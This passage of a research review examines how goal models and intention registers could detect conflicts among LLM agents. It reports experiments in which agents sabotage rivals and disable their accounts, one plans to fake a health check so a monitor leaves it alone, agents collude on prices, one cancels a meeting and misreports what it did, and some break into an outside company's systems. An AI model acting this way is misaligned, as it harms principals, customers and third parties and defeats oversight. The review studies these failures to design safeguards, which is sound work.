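Now the Rust agent does better by leaving the Go agent alone, even while the Go agent is blocking it. The translation has turned the agents' power to hurt each other into a reason for each to want the other to win. But an agent can need its rival not to interfere without wanting it to succeed. An agent that fears interference may make a deal, or it may disable its rival first, as some of the agents in Anthropic's experiment did. The principals also might not welcome agents that value one another's payoffs, since such agents might collude against them.

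The companion reports do not solve this problem. Two of them cover trust and teamwork and, by Pant and Yu's summary, add further reasons for an actor to value other actors' payoffs. In the reciprocity report, an actor can punish a partner only by cooperating less. The response is also 0 whenever D is 0, so two rivals that need nothing from each other would never react to what the other does. Pant and Yu leave "competitive harm", meaning direct losses that actors impose on rivals, to a later series of reports.

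In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) turn the four reports into 20 simulated environments for training software agents. They acknowledge that this version cannot represent sabotage and plan to include it in the next one. They also warn that an agent may still harm its partner if its own gain exceeds D times the partner's loss. In the blocking game, an agent that starts blocking gains 30 and its rival loses 50, so the agent has an incentive to block only if D is below 0.6.

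A preliminary extension comes closer to a term for harm. Besides investing, each agent chooses how much of the joint value to seize, from 0 to 1. One setting, η, determines how much a seizing agent gains, and another, β, how much seizing shrinks the value that the agents share. (These symbols have other meanings in the earlier reports.) Suppose the joint value is 100 and two agents have equal shares. Leaving their investments and D aside, they would receive:

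| Setting | Neither seizes | One seizes | Both seize |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.4, β = 0.6 | 50 each | 75 and 35 | 60 each |
| η = 0.4, β = 0.9 | 50 each | 67.5 and 27.5 | 45 each |

The first row uses the values at which Pant and Yu calibrated the extension. With these values, both agents are better off if both seize than if neither does, unlike in a destructive conflict. The second row has the same pattern as the blocking game, because each agent gains by seizing but both lose if both do it, although taking more of a joint product is different from shutting down a rival's program.

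Other models do include losses from competition. *Cooperate to Compete (2026)* models organisations that jointly train a machine-learning model while competing for customers. Each organisation's payoff includes a loss or benefit from competition, and organisations receive compensation from their competitors. Dann and colleagues' scheduler can also give a rival's success a negative value. Either approach could represent the clash between the migration agents if someone can estimate how much each agent loses when another wins.

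### Which outcomes hold in every equilibrium

The migration goals are awkward to describe as amounts of investment, because a version either stays in service or does not. Rational verification combines game theory with the temporal logic that KAOS uses. Each agent has a goal such as ◊□ Rust ("the backend eventually becomes a Rust program and stays one") and prefers outcomes in which its goal holds. A strategy specifies what an agent does after every possible history. The analyst checks whether a property holds in at least one equilibrium or in all of them. Unlike the KAOS consistency check, this accounts for what agents with their own interests would choose.

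A small version of the migration example shows the difference. On each turn, the Rust agent and the Go agent each either install their own version or wait. If only one installs, its version runs. If both install at once, the backend goes down. The game has at least three equilibria:

- The Rust agent installs on every turn and the Go agent always waits. The Go agent cannot do better, because installing would only take the backend down.
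- The Go agent installs on every turn and the Rust agent always waits.
- Both install on every turn, and the backend stays down. Neither agent achieves its goal, but neither could achieve it by stopping.

| Property | Holds in some equilibrium | Holds in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| One version ends up permanently in service | Yes | No |
| The backend stays down forever | Yes | No |
| At most one agent achieves its goal | Yes | Yes |

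The analyst can then test a new rule, under which the backend host accepts the first installation, refuses all later ones and, if two arrive at once, accepts the Rust version. In every equilibrium, one version now ends up permanently in service, but it is always the Rust version, because the Rust agent can guarantee success by installing on the first turn. The rule has decided the conflict, although it looked like a minor technical detail. The analyst would still have to ask whether anyone had the authority to decide it that way.

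This method needs no invented payoffs such as 50 and 80, a considerable advantage over the blocking game. However, it does need every agent's goal and a complete list of each agent's options. It can also require a great deal of computation, because it has to compare whole strategies. When a game has several equilibria, the method does not predict which one will occur. In the original version of the small example, an endless fight and a complete surrender by the Go agent are both equilibria.

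### Conflicts that exist only in an agent's beliefs

A standard equilibrium analysis assumes that the agents understand the game they are in. The migration agents didn't understand theirs, because each knew only its own instructions. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette et al., 2025) uses an existing model that can represent such misunderstandings. In this model, each agent has a set of actions, a ranked list of goals and beliefs that may be wrong.

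In this model, an agent has a conflict if, given its beliefs, it has no dominant strategy, meaning one that serves its goals better than every alternative. Rakow and colleagues give the example of two vehicles approaching a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. Each wants to go ahead without a collision, but both can do so only if they agree on who waits.

The model represents both the real situation and the agents' beliefs, so it can distinguish actual conflicts from imagined ones. If an agent believes there is a conflict but some solution would satisfy everyone, better information may be enough to end it. An agent can also miss a real conflict. For example, a self-driving car may pass a cyclist too closely without noticing that the cyclist is uncomfortable, so it is unaware that saving time conflicts with avoiding discomfort.

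Rakow and colleagues describe three ways for designers to remove a conflict, and each could be tried in the migration example.

| What designers change | Self-driving car | Migration agents |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Improve its ability to recognise a cyclist's discomfort | Tell each agent about the others' instructions |
| Possible actions | Prevent it from overtaking cyclists closely | Remove the rights that allow lockouts |
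| Goals | Accept a longer journey | Let each principal accept a version on a separate machine |

Only the change of goals would remove the contradiction between the principals. The other two changes might still have prevented much of the sabotage.

However, each agent's dominant strategy in the blocking game is to block. Taken literally, the game therefore does not count as a conflict under the definition, even though the agents are ruining each other's work. Rakow and colleagues also describe a conflict more simply, as a situation in which no available option satisfies all the relevant goals or values. That description fits the migration example better.

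They also propose limits on when a vehicle may settle a conflict by itself. In their example, a car on a motorway may choose between lower emissions, a shorter journey and smoother traffic. If it is 85% confident that the journey will take more than 20% longer than planned, it must ask the driver. A migration agent could follow a similar rule and consult its principal when it is fairly sure that another agent has an incompatible instruction.

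Rakow and colleagues report no experiments, and they say that making such decisions in real time is an open challenge. In the migration example, the agent would also need a way to learn the other agents' instructions before the fighting started.

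## Checking declared intentions while agents run

The migration agents could have learned of one another's instructions from a shared register in which every agent declared its intentions. Software would compare each new entry with the existing ones and warn of any clash. Agents could update the register as they worked, whereas an analyst's diagram shows only the goals that existed when she drew it.

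### Why design-time models go out of date

*Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026) considers industrial plants in which separate programs schedule production, manage energy and direct vehicles. An operator might want to finish one order as fast as possible while keeping the plant's energy use below 80% of its peak load. Engineers turn these goals into setpoints, target values such as a temperature that a controller maintains. The controller receives these values without the reasons for them, a problem Markaj and colleagues call lost intent.

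Other problems arise once the plant is running. Someone may add an agent whose goal contradicts an existing one, and the conflict stays hidden until the load exceeds a limit or an order is late. A customer may also cancel an order, yet the plant keeps working on it. Until now, engineers have reconciled goals in advance and operators have watched for trouble. Markaj and colleagues argue that this safeguard disappears as autonomous programs replace these engineers and operators.

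A study of coding agents suggests that a record of an agent's actions does not reliably show other agents its reasons. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents separate requirements that affected the same code. In runs where the agents took turns, an agent overwrote its predecessor's work in 15% of handovers when it could see only the current files, and in 30% when it could also see the history of edits. The transcripts suggest that agents often judged the earlier edits against their own requirement and replaced them as mistakes.

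### The Intention Abstraction Layer

Markaj and colleagues propose a layer of software between those who set goals, whether people or agents, and the controllers that carry them out. The layer records each intention in four parts, along with where it came from:

- Goal: what the person or agent wants to achieve.
- Abstract solution: the general strategy, without technical details.
- Requirement: the constraints that must hold.
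- Context: the situation in which the intention is valid.

An intention passes through the layer as follows:

1. An operator or agent states a goal in ordinary language.
2. A language model translates the statement into the four parts. It may use only terms from an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the things in the plant and the relations between them.
3. A monitor compares the new intention with every active one. It reports a conflict if two intentions affect the same resource at overlapping times and have incompatible limits.
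4. Another module explains the conflict in ordinary language and, where possible, proposes a solution.
5. The operator or the agent concerned accepts or rejects the proposal.

In the prototype, only the second step uses a language model. Ordinary code makes the comparison, so the same entries always give the same result. The layer advises and never controls the equipment. This keeps an unpredictable model away from safety-critical controls, but it means agents can ignore a warning.

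### One batch and one limit

The researchers tested the prototype on two sentences. A production scheduler wanted to run a high-temperature batch, and an energy manager wanted to limit the plant's load. Their entries might look like this:

| Part | Production scheduler | Energy manager |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The batch is finished | The plant avoids high loads |
| Abstract solution | Run the batch at high temperature | Cap the total load |
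| Requirement | About 92% of peak load | Less than 80% of peak load |
| Context | 14:00 to 16:00 | 13:00 to 17:00 |

Both entries concern the plant's electrical load. They overlap from the later start, 14:00, to the earlier end, 16:00. During that time the batch exceeds the cap by 92 − 80 = 12 percentage points. The monitor grades conflicts by this margin and rated this one high severity. The layer proposed reducing the batch's demand or deferring it until 17:00, so that it would end at 19:00 instead of 16:00. In the simulation, the load exceeded the cap without the layer and stayed below it when the batch was deferred.

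Both proposals require the production scheduler to give way. Raising the cap for two hours would also remove the conflict, but someone would need to know why the cap exists and who may change it. The 12-point excess may be an underestimate. The simulation adds the batch's demand to the demand from the plant's other equipment, so if the batch alone draws 92% and everything else draws 5%, the total is 17 points above the cap.

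This single simulated scenario shows only that the mechanism can work. Markaj and colleagues also wanted to know whether a language model can translate goals well enough for industrial use, but two sentences are too few to tell. They sensibly saved the model's translations so that others could reproduce the result, but this means the test doesn't estimate how often the model mistranslates a goal.

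The comparison has gaps. As the researchers describe it, the monitor checks for conflicts between two intentions. Two batches that each draw 45% would both respect the cap, but together they would draw 90%. The simulation of total load could reveal this, but the test included only one batch. The researchers criticise older rule-based software for detecting only the conflicts that engineers anticipated. Their own comparison of resources, times and limits is more general but has a similar weakness. If vibration from one machine spoils another's measurements, the monitor will miss the conflict unless someone has included vibration in the vocabulary.

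The idea comes from Markaj's earlier work on designing process plants, such as chemical works, from interchangeable modules. *Intention-based engineering for the early design phases* (Markaj, Fay and colleagues, 2022) used an ontology to record engineers' intentions and derived the modules' automation from them. *Towards a systematic and knowledge-based requirements and conceptual engineering* applied the approach to plants that make hydrogen from water and electricity, using bus refuelling, steelmaking and ammonia production as examples. One purpose was to help specialists from different disciplines understand one another's decisions and find conflicts early. Those models already contained goals, abstract solutions and requirements. The 2026 layer adds the context and keeps the entries in use after the design is finished.

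### Vehicles that declare their manoeuvres

Connected vehicles already broadcast their position and speed, but not what they are about to do. *MIND-CAVs* (Mondal, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which vehicles also declare their intentions and wait for approval. Each declaration contains a goal (such as a target lane), the type of manoeuvre, a time limit and safety constraints. It comes with a plan whose steps each specify a lane, a speed and a duration.

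The vehicle sends both to a roadside server, where a model that processes text and images compares them with the plans already approved. It can approve the plan, revise it once or reject it. Ordinary code then checks any plan the model has approved or revised. The code rejects the plan if, at any time t, two vehicles would be in the same lane and too close together:

laneᵢ(t) = laneₖ(t) and |sᵢ(t) − sₖ(t)| < d

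Here, s is a vehicle's position along the road and d is the safe distance. If the server takes too long to reply, the vehicle stays in its lane, slows down and leaves a larger gap. The server also logs each declaration, the decision and the reason for it.

When plans conflict, emergency vehicles have priority, followed by whichever vehicle made its request first. The code enforces the safe distance but not this order of priority, which is only an instruction in the model's prompt. Read literally, the rule also gives ordinary vehicles little room to negotiate. A new request always comes later than the approved plans, so it loses any conflict with them, and only the vehicle with priority is offered a revised plan.

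Mondal and colleagues compared the system with three baselines: vehicles that each react only to what they observe, a central controller that handles requests in order of arrival, and vehicles that follow a policy learned through multi-agent reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes during training. They ran each method ten times in each of three simulated scenarios, always with two vehicles on a four-lane highway. The table gives averages per run. An "unsafe gap" means less than 5 metres between the vehicles.

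| Scenario and measure | MIND-CAVs | Isolated vehicles | First come, first served | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle crosses to the far lane: seconds | 29.1 | 38.6 | 40.2 | 40.9 |
| Unsafe gaps | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Unnecessary braking | 0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| The vehicles change lanes in opposite directions: seconds | 39.5 | 44.7 | 46.1 | 44.9 |
| Unsafe gaps | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
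| Unnecessary braking | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| One vehicle must reach an exit: seconds | 39.6 | 40.7 | 42.0 | 41.3 |
| Unsafe gaps | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Unnecessary braking | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

MIND-CAVs had its clearest advantage in the first scenario, where the second vehicle only had to stay in its lane. The benefit was smaller in the second scenario, which is the better test of conflicting intentions. MIND-CAVs was about five seconds faster than the best baseline there, but its 95% confidence interval overlaps those of all three baselines. It had as many unsafe gaps as they did and slightly more unnecessary braking than first come, first served.

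The counts of unsafe gaps are also hard to interpret. The vehicles start side by side in adjacent lanes, and highway lanes are usually less than 4 metres wide, so every run should begin with an unsafe gap by the published definition. The study does not test declarations separately from the rest of the system, so the improvement may come from better planning by the model.

The system may be too slow for real roads. The researchers estimate that a revised plan takes 690 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 20 metres. The estimate assumes a revision of only ten tokens (words or parts of words), which seems too few for a list of lanes, speeds and durations. At their rate of 22 tokens a second, a 50-token plan would take 2.3 seconds to write, and the car would travel 63 metres.

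### Registering the migration agents

Anthropic's agents had no register, but suppose each migration agent had to register before deploying anything. The Rust agent registers first, and its entry requires the running backend to be a Rust program from then on. The monitor has no other entry to compare it with. The Go agent's entry then conflicts with the Rust agent's, and the TypeScript agent's entry conflicts with both, so the monitor finds all three conflicts before deployment.

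This works only if all three agents register truthfully and in a common vocabulary. One agent may write "the backend" and another "the Python service", and the vocabulary has to identify these as the same thing. It also has to state that only one program can run there at a time. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) provides general terms for intentions, goals and plans, but somebody would still have to add the facts about this backend.

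A scheme without such a vocabulary can prevent duplicated work but not contradictory work. An engineer at Anthropic had parallel Claude agents claim tasks by writing text files to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control program git forces the second to choose another. But git would accept claims in files named "migrate to Rust" and "migrate to Go", because the file names differ.

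Someone still has to decide what happens after a warning. Markaj and colleagues' layer would notify an operator or the agents, but the three principals may not share an operator. The priority rule in MIND-CAVs would give the Rust agent precedence merely because it registered first. A register of intentions does not show who has permission to replace the backend.

### Would a warning change what the agents do?

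The closest evidence comes from Mediratta and colleagues. In their "contradictory" tasks, two agents must change the same code, and their separate solutions cannot simply be merged. The table shows how often the combined code met both requirements when the agents worked at the same time. The last column averages the results for six combinations of an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and the software that runs it.

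| What the agents knew or could do | Claude Opus 4.8 | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knew of the other | 16% | 19% |
| Each knew that the other existed | 26% | 19% |
| They could exchange messages | 20% | 24% |
| Each had the other's requirement and could exchange messages | 56% | 48% |
| For comparison, one agent had both requirements | 62% | 60% |

The fourth row resembles a truthful register, and the improvement is large. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 28 of 50 tasks instead of 8. Knowing only that another agent existed made no significant difference. However, the agents in the fourth row were also instructed to solve both problems together, so knowing the other agent's requirement may not explain the whole improvement. Every task also had a solution that satisfied both requirements, whereas no solution satisfies all the migration goals if each principal wants her version to replace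 the others.

Most Opus 4.8 agents sent messages before they began editing, but the recipients often read them too late. Recipients checked for messages mainly at the start and end of a turn. They read only 21% to 23% of messages before making their first edit and left about a third unread. These findings favour checking for conflicts at registration, before an agent starts work, as long as the agent has to wait for the result.

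Other experiments suggest that agents may recognise a conflict and carry on anyway. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 268 cases in which the agent's task needed a resource already in use, such as a graphics processor or a meeting room. In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its task and the existing task failed. One agent, for example, cancelled a team's recurring meeting to book the room for a client, then reported only that it had made the booking. Instructing agents to protect existing tasks reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

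Xie and colleagues chose situations in which conflict was certain and gave the agents enough access to interfere, so their figure does not measure how often agents interfere in normal use. The agents also could not tell from their access rights who owned the existing task. A register could supply the owner's name, which might make agents more careful, but Xie and colleagues did not test this. Until someone does, it seems unwise to rely on advice alone where an agent could do serious damage. Requiring approval before the agent acts, as MIND-CAVs does, is safer if the agent cannot bypass the check.

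### How registration can fail

In KAOS terms, anything that hides a conflict from the register is an obstacle to the goal of finding conflicts before they cause harm. The simplest obstacle is an agent that never registers. If the TypeScript agent didn't register, the Rust and Go principals might settle their conflict and still lose the backend. Markaj and colleagues propose a passive mode, in which the layer infers intentions from the schedules and setpoints it observes, but their prototype handles only stated intentions. They also leave verifying agents' identities to future work, so one agent might register in another's name. The backend host could instead refuse changes from any agent without an approved entry. MIND-CAVs includes a similar approval step in simulation, but both vehicles always took part and there was no other traffic.

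A language model might also misread a goal, for example by recording "migrate the backend to Rust" as a wish for a Rust version to exist somewhere. The monitor would then wrongly find no conflict, and the agents would start work. The ontology cannot prevent this, because the wrong reading also uses valid terms. Even if the model translated 98% of goals correctly, a register with 50 entries would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of containing at least one error, assuming errors were independent. Markaj and colleagues suggest that the operator should confirm each entry, even when the monitor finds no conflict, but they have not built this step. The safety check in MIND-CAVs has been built, but it compares vehicles' plans with one another, not with what the passengers wanted.

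Entries can become outdated too. If a customer cancels the order behind the 92% batch, its entry may keep causing conflicts over energy that nobody needs. Markaj and colleagues' store is meant to let users update, replace or retire entries, but someone has to report the cancellation, and their test does not include a cancelled order. Zuppiroli and colleagues' vocabulary can record when an intention starts and ends. In MIND-CAVs, every plan has a time limit, after which the vehicle returns to cautious driving. A time limit suits a lane change better than a migration, which has no obvious end date. A migration agent's entry could instead expire unless the agent renews it every hour, which would remove abandoned goals.

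Finally, an agent may depart from its declaration, even without meaning to deceive. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents reached a concrete agreement in 59% of their conversations about contradictory tasks, but sometimes failed even after agreeing on a correct design. In some cases, each agent left the merging to the other. Markaj and colleagues propose inferring an agent's intention from its actions and comparing it with the declared one, but they have only sketched this remedy. MIND-CAVs logs both the approved plans and the vehicles' movements, which would make such a comparison possible, but its researchers do not report one.

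Some agents may also give false signals about what they are doing. In Anthropic's experiment, an Opus 4.6 agent planned to make the Rust backend identify itself as TypeScript in its health check, an automatic status report, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone. A register that relied on the same report would record the wrong version as running. The comparison therefore needs evidence that the agents cannot alter, such as logs on a machine they cannot access.

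## What goal models miss about language-model agents

Every method so far, including the register of intentions, relies on an analyst who can write down what each agent is trying to do. Critics doubt that anyone can know this, or that a language model behaves consistently enough for that knowledge to be useful. Agents can also do harm when none of their goals conflict.

### Nobody can observe an intention

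*What Happens to Intentional Concepts in Requirements Engineering* (Jureta, 2017) starts from the assumption that "I cannot know your intentional states". Jureta had helped to develop goal-based methods, but he had also helped to launch about a dozen software products and businesses, and some had suffered because their requirements mainly recorded what people supposedly wanted. In his example, a person orders coffee with a friend. She may want the coffee, or only want to talk. An observer can ask her, watch her and revise his guess, but no reproducible procedure will turn the guess into knowledge.

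Jureta identifies six problems with requirements that are meant to capture what people want. The examples from the migration case are illustrations.

| Problem | What goes wrong | In the migration example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-verifiable | Nobody can confirm what a person wants | The principal may want Rust, or only want to please a colleague who does |
| Uncertain | The requirement concerns what she will want once the system exists | She won't use the new backend for months |
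| Speculative | She may never have experienced what she is asking for | She has never worked with a Rust backend |
| Expiring | She may stop wanting it before it is finished | Someone fixes the slow Python program in the meantime |
| Distorted | She may give partial or misleading information | She says she wants speed but mainly wants Rust experience |
| Incomplete | She may leave out what seems obvious to her | She doesn't mention that other people use the server |

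Jureta concludes that concepts such as "goal" and "intention" are less relevant to requirements than researchers have assumed, though not irrelevant. He would write each requirement as a hypothesis and record its source, its age, how others can test it, what they need for the test, and the risk that it is wrong. For example, one of his ventures aimed to remove the bias that brokers introduce into freight prices. As a hypothesis, this meant that shippers would pay systematically less than brokers had charged for comparable shipments. Jureta acknowledges that his argument is based only on personal experience, not rigorous research.

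One reply is that a goal model does not need access to anyone's mind. Zave and Jackson, whom Jureta discusses, define requirements as statements about how people would like the environment to be, and an analyst can record such statements without guessing at the intentions behind them. Jureta answers that the model still depends on intentions, because a goal is in it only if somebody wants it. He is right about the principals, but an agent's goal in the model can be the one its principal assigned, which anyone with access to the instructions can read. The analyst can record that the Rust agent has instructions to put a Rust version into service without deciding whether a language model wants anything.

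She can then compare the agent's behaviour with its assignment. Some agents in Anthropic's experiment disabled the other agents' user accounts. Translating and testing a program does not require this, so a monitor could report it without any theory of the agent's motives. Any action outside the assignment is a reason to investigate, but this check can miss an agent's other purposes, because an action that fits the assignment may also serve them.

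The reply also leaves Jureta's six problems unsolved for the principals, and his remedy complements a goal model well in their case. If the Rust principal wants speed, the analyst can write down the hypothesis that a Rust version will respond twice as fast, then test it on one module. If the hypothesis is wrong, the principal may drop her request, which would end that conflict before any agent changes the server.

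### Agents that behave differently from run to run

In *4D-ARE*, Bo Yu of Tencent (not Eric Yu) and Zhao (2026) argue that goal-oriented methods suit an older kind of software. They say that these methods assume consistent behaviour, treat failures as exceptions and produce specifications for code. By contrast, agents built on language models behave probabilistically, need explicit prohibitions as primary requirements, and receive their specification as a prompt.

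The claim about consistency is too strong. Eric Yu designed i* for actors that nobody can fully predict, and KAOS models include people. KAOS can also express a prohibition as a goal that something never happens. The point about prompts is better, because neither an i* diagram nor a KAOS formula specifies what an engineer should write in a prompt.

Yu and Zhao's own method produces a structured prompt. Experts list the questions an agent should answer, the causes it should consider, its data sources, the rules for interpreting the data, and what it must not do. Yu and Zhao tried this at a bank, with an agent that explains the performance of staff who look after clients. When they asked why one region was behind its target, an agent with general instructions mostly listed figures. The agent with the structured prompt linked the shortfall to infrequent client visits, weak marketing coverage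 and three new competitors.

Yu and Zhao also compared the two prompts on 20 questions. With the structured prompt, the average number of prohibited statements per answer, such as recommendations about personnel, fell from 2.1 to 0.1. The average number of types of cause and result covered, out of four, rose from 1.2 to 3.8. The rise in coverage means little, because the structured prompt tells the agent to cover all four types. The drop in prohibited statements is more interesting, but Yu and Zhao wrote the questions themselves and a single rater did the counting. They call the results preliminary. An average of 0.1 means about two prohibited statements in 20 answers, so the written prohibitions reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The comparison did not include a prompt based on i* or KAOS, so it cannot show that the new method is better than those.

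Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, interviewed 36 practitioners about how they develop requirements for agents. They object that KAOS and Tropos assume rational agents whose reasoning an engineer has designed. With a language model, the engineer influences behaviour indirectly, through prompts and descriptions of tools. From the interviews they derived a theory called BARD (Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery), which describes a repeating process:

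1. Scope: the team decides which parts of the work need an agent.
2. Build: it writes the prompt and chooses the model and tools.
3. Evaluate: it judges the agent's behaviour with test sets, unusual cases and repeated runs.
4. Discover: failures reveal requirements that nobody had written down, and the team starts again.

One practitioner described a log-analysis agent that took the word "analyst" in its prompt so literally that it began writing scripts to scan computers outside the organisation. He proposed rewriting the prompt. Someone building a goal model could have included "never scan outside systems", but only if they had thought of it.

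The interviews are good evidence that many teams discover requirements in this way. Twenty-four participants contributed to that finding, and six later reviewed the theory and confirmed it. But the researchers relied on what practitioners told them and did not inspect their prompts or tests. One participant's project was small and well defined, and its initial requirements proved nearly right. Cannavale and colleagues also expect the theory to apply less well in regulated or safety-critical fields, where teams must specify more in advance. KAOS draws many of its examples from such fields, including trains, aircraft and mine pumps.

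The interviews are good evidence against finishing a goal model before the agent has run. Yu and Zhao, by contrast, want engineers to work out the specification before they write any prompts. Neither paper argues against having a goal model. When tests reveal a new requirement, the analyst can add it to the model and check it against the goals of other teams' agents. The BARD process does not include this check.

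Probabilistic behaviour also affects how much testing an agent needs. If an agent breaks a prohibition in 5% of runs, a team that tests it 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no violation. The rate can also vary greatly between models, as can the effect of a safeguard. When Almohammadi and colleagues tested a safety gate on AgentHarm, it noticeably helped only two of seven models.

### Harm without a conflict between the agents

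In a pricing game from Anthropic's August 2026 study, three to eight agents sold the same product to customers who bought from the cheapest seller. The researchers gave the agents identical wholesale prices and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents used a public list of offers to match one another's prices to the penny.

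An invented example shows why sellers might collude. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per unit, and 100 customers each buy one unit per round. If all three sellers agree to charge 16, each makes a profit of 200 per round. A seller that charges 15.90 instead takes every customer and makes 590 that round, but if the others then cut their prices to 10, nobody makes a profit after that. Keeping to the agreement would earn that seller more by the third round, when its total profit would reach 600. Under the agreement, every customer pays 6 more than the product cost the seller.

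In a goal model of the sellers alone, the agreement would help all of them and so look like a good solution. If the analyst adds customers as actors who depend on the sellers for low prices, she can show that the agreement harms those customers.

But she still has to consider that the sellers may have an agreement. In Yu's terms, having three sellers insures customers against one that overcharges. Pant and Yu's dependency score would likewise give each of three equally good sellers a criticality of 1/3, meaning that each is easy to replace. If the sellers act together, customers have nowhere else to go and the value should be 1, even though the actors and dependencies are the same. A register of commitments would not reveal a silent agreement either, because no seller promises anything.

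The evidence for silent collusion is weaker than the evidence for the explicit agreements. Fierce competition can also lead identical sellers to charge the same price, close to their wholesale cost. The matching prices indicate collusion only if they stayed well above that cost, and Anthropic does not report how high they were.

In another experiment, agents shared a job queue on a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

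The agents competed for capacity, but their goals were compatible if the system could eventually process every job. A diagram of the agents alone would show only that they all depended on the same queue. Adding the queue's owner, who wants the system to stay responsive, would show that constant requests harm someone. How serious the harm looks depends on how the method combines the agents' effects. Suppose ten agents each affect responsiveness with a weight of −10. GRL adds these up to −100, which means complete failure. Giorgini and colleagues' numerical method keeps only the largest value, so it gives 0.1 against the goal however many agents there are.

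The analyst would also have to expect the agents to act alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a branch of their code. An analyst who assumes that agents will choose different times or methods may therefore badly underestimate the load. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

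Groups can also fail when the goal model includes every agent and they all share the same goal. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to individual agents favoured the right one. A majority chose correctly in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other language models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. An i* diagram could show that each agent depends on the others for information, but not whether they will volunteer it or believe one another.

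Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated through channels nobody had intended them to use. A goal model of the test would probably have left out Hugging Face, and it would have shown no conflict between the agents, because they were all trying to do well on the test.

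### Teams in which nobody owns the safety goal

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with cooperating teams that used the same Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27:

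(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The budget allowed for treating only 14 patients and catching at most half the cases. A KAOS consistency check could find this conflict but could not predict which goal the agents would sacrifice.

In the other programming task, the agents had to recommend 50 of 90 news articles. No more than 5% of the recommendations could be misinformation, and the articles needed at least five million views in total. Srinivasan and colleagues describe these goals as jointly infeasible, but a full list of 50 could not meet either goal even on its own. Since 45 of the 90 articles were misinformation, any list of 50 included at least five of them, or 10%. The 50 most viewed articles together had only about 4.3 million views.

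The single agent did the whole task. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not contact one another. The table shows how many percentage points the team's average safety score was below the single agent's. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught. For news, it is the share of recommendations that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
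| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned parts. They were less likely to run the complete program on real data and discover that it missed patients. When they did discover the problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

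To test this explanation, the researchers used a language model to find these behaviours in the agents' transcripts. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. After the researchers controlled for whether any agent tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the gap shrank to 4 points. In the news task it shrank only from 12 points to 10, and the change was not statistically significant. The explanation is therefore convincing for sepsis but not for news. Even for sepsis, the researchers do not claim to have proved that the behaviours caused the gap, because they could randomly assign only the team structures, not the behaviours.

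Two remedies worked best in combination. One was a safety lead, a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and authorized to change any file. The other was a safety document, which the project manager wrote before dividing up the work. The table shows the average improvement over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
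| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Both | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Together they more than closed the sepsis gap and closed about two-thirds of the news gap. In the sepsis task, neither peer review nor telling every coder to take responsibility for safety reliably helped. A similar pattern appeared when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical projects such as predatory lending. The teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single agent's, and adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's. The researchers tested only Claude models. They also treat the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one, though a hospital might prefer a different one.

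A careful KAOS analyst might have proposed the safety lead before the experiment. KAOS requires analysts to divide goals until a single agent can ensure each one. Even if all eight coders meet their goals, the finished program may not catch 95% of cases, so the safety goal still needs an agent responsible for it. That agent must be able to monitor the program's results and change any part of it, as the safety lead could. But the same diagram would describe all five models' teams, even though their sepsis gaps ranged from 1 point to 59.

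### How two reviews classify the risks

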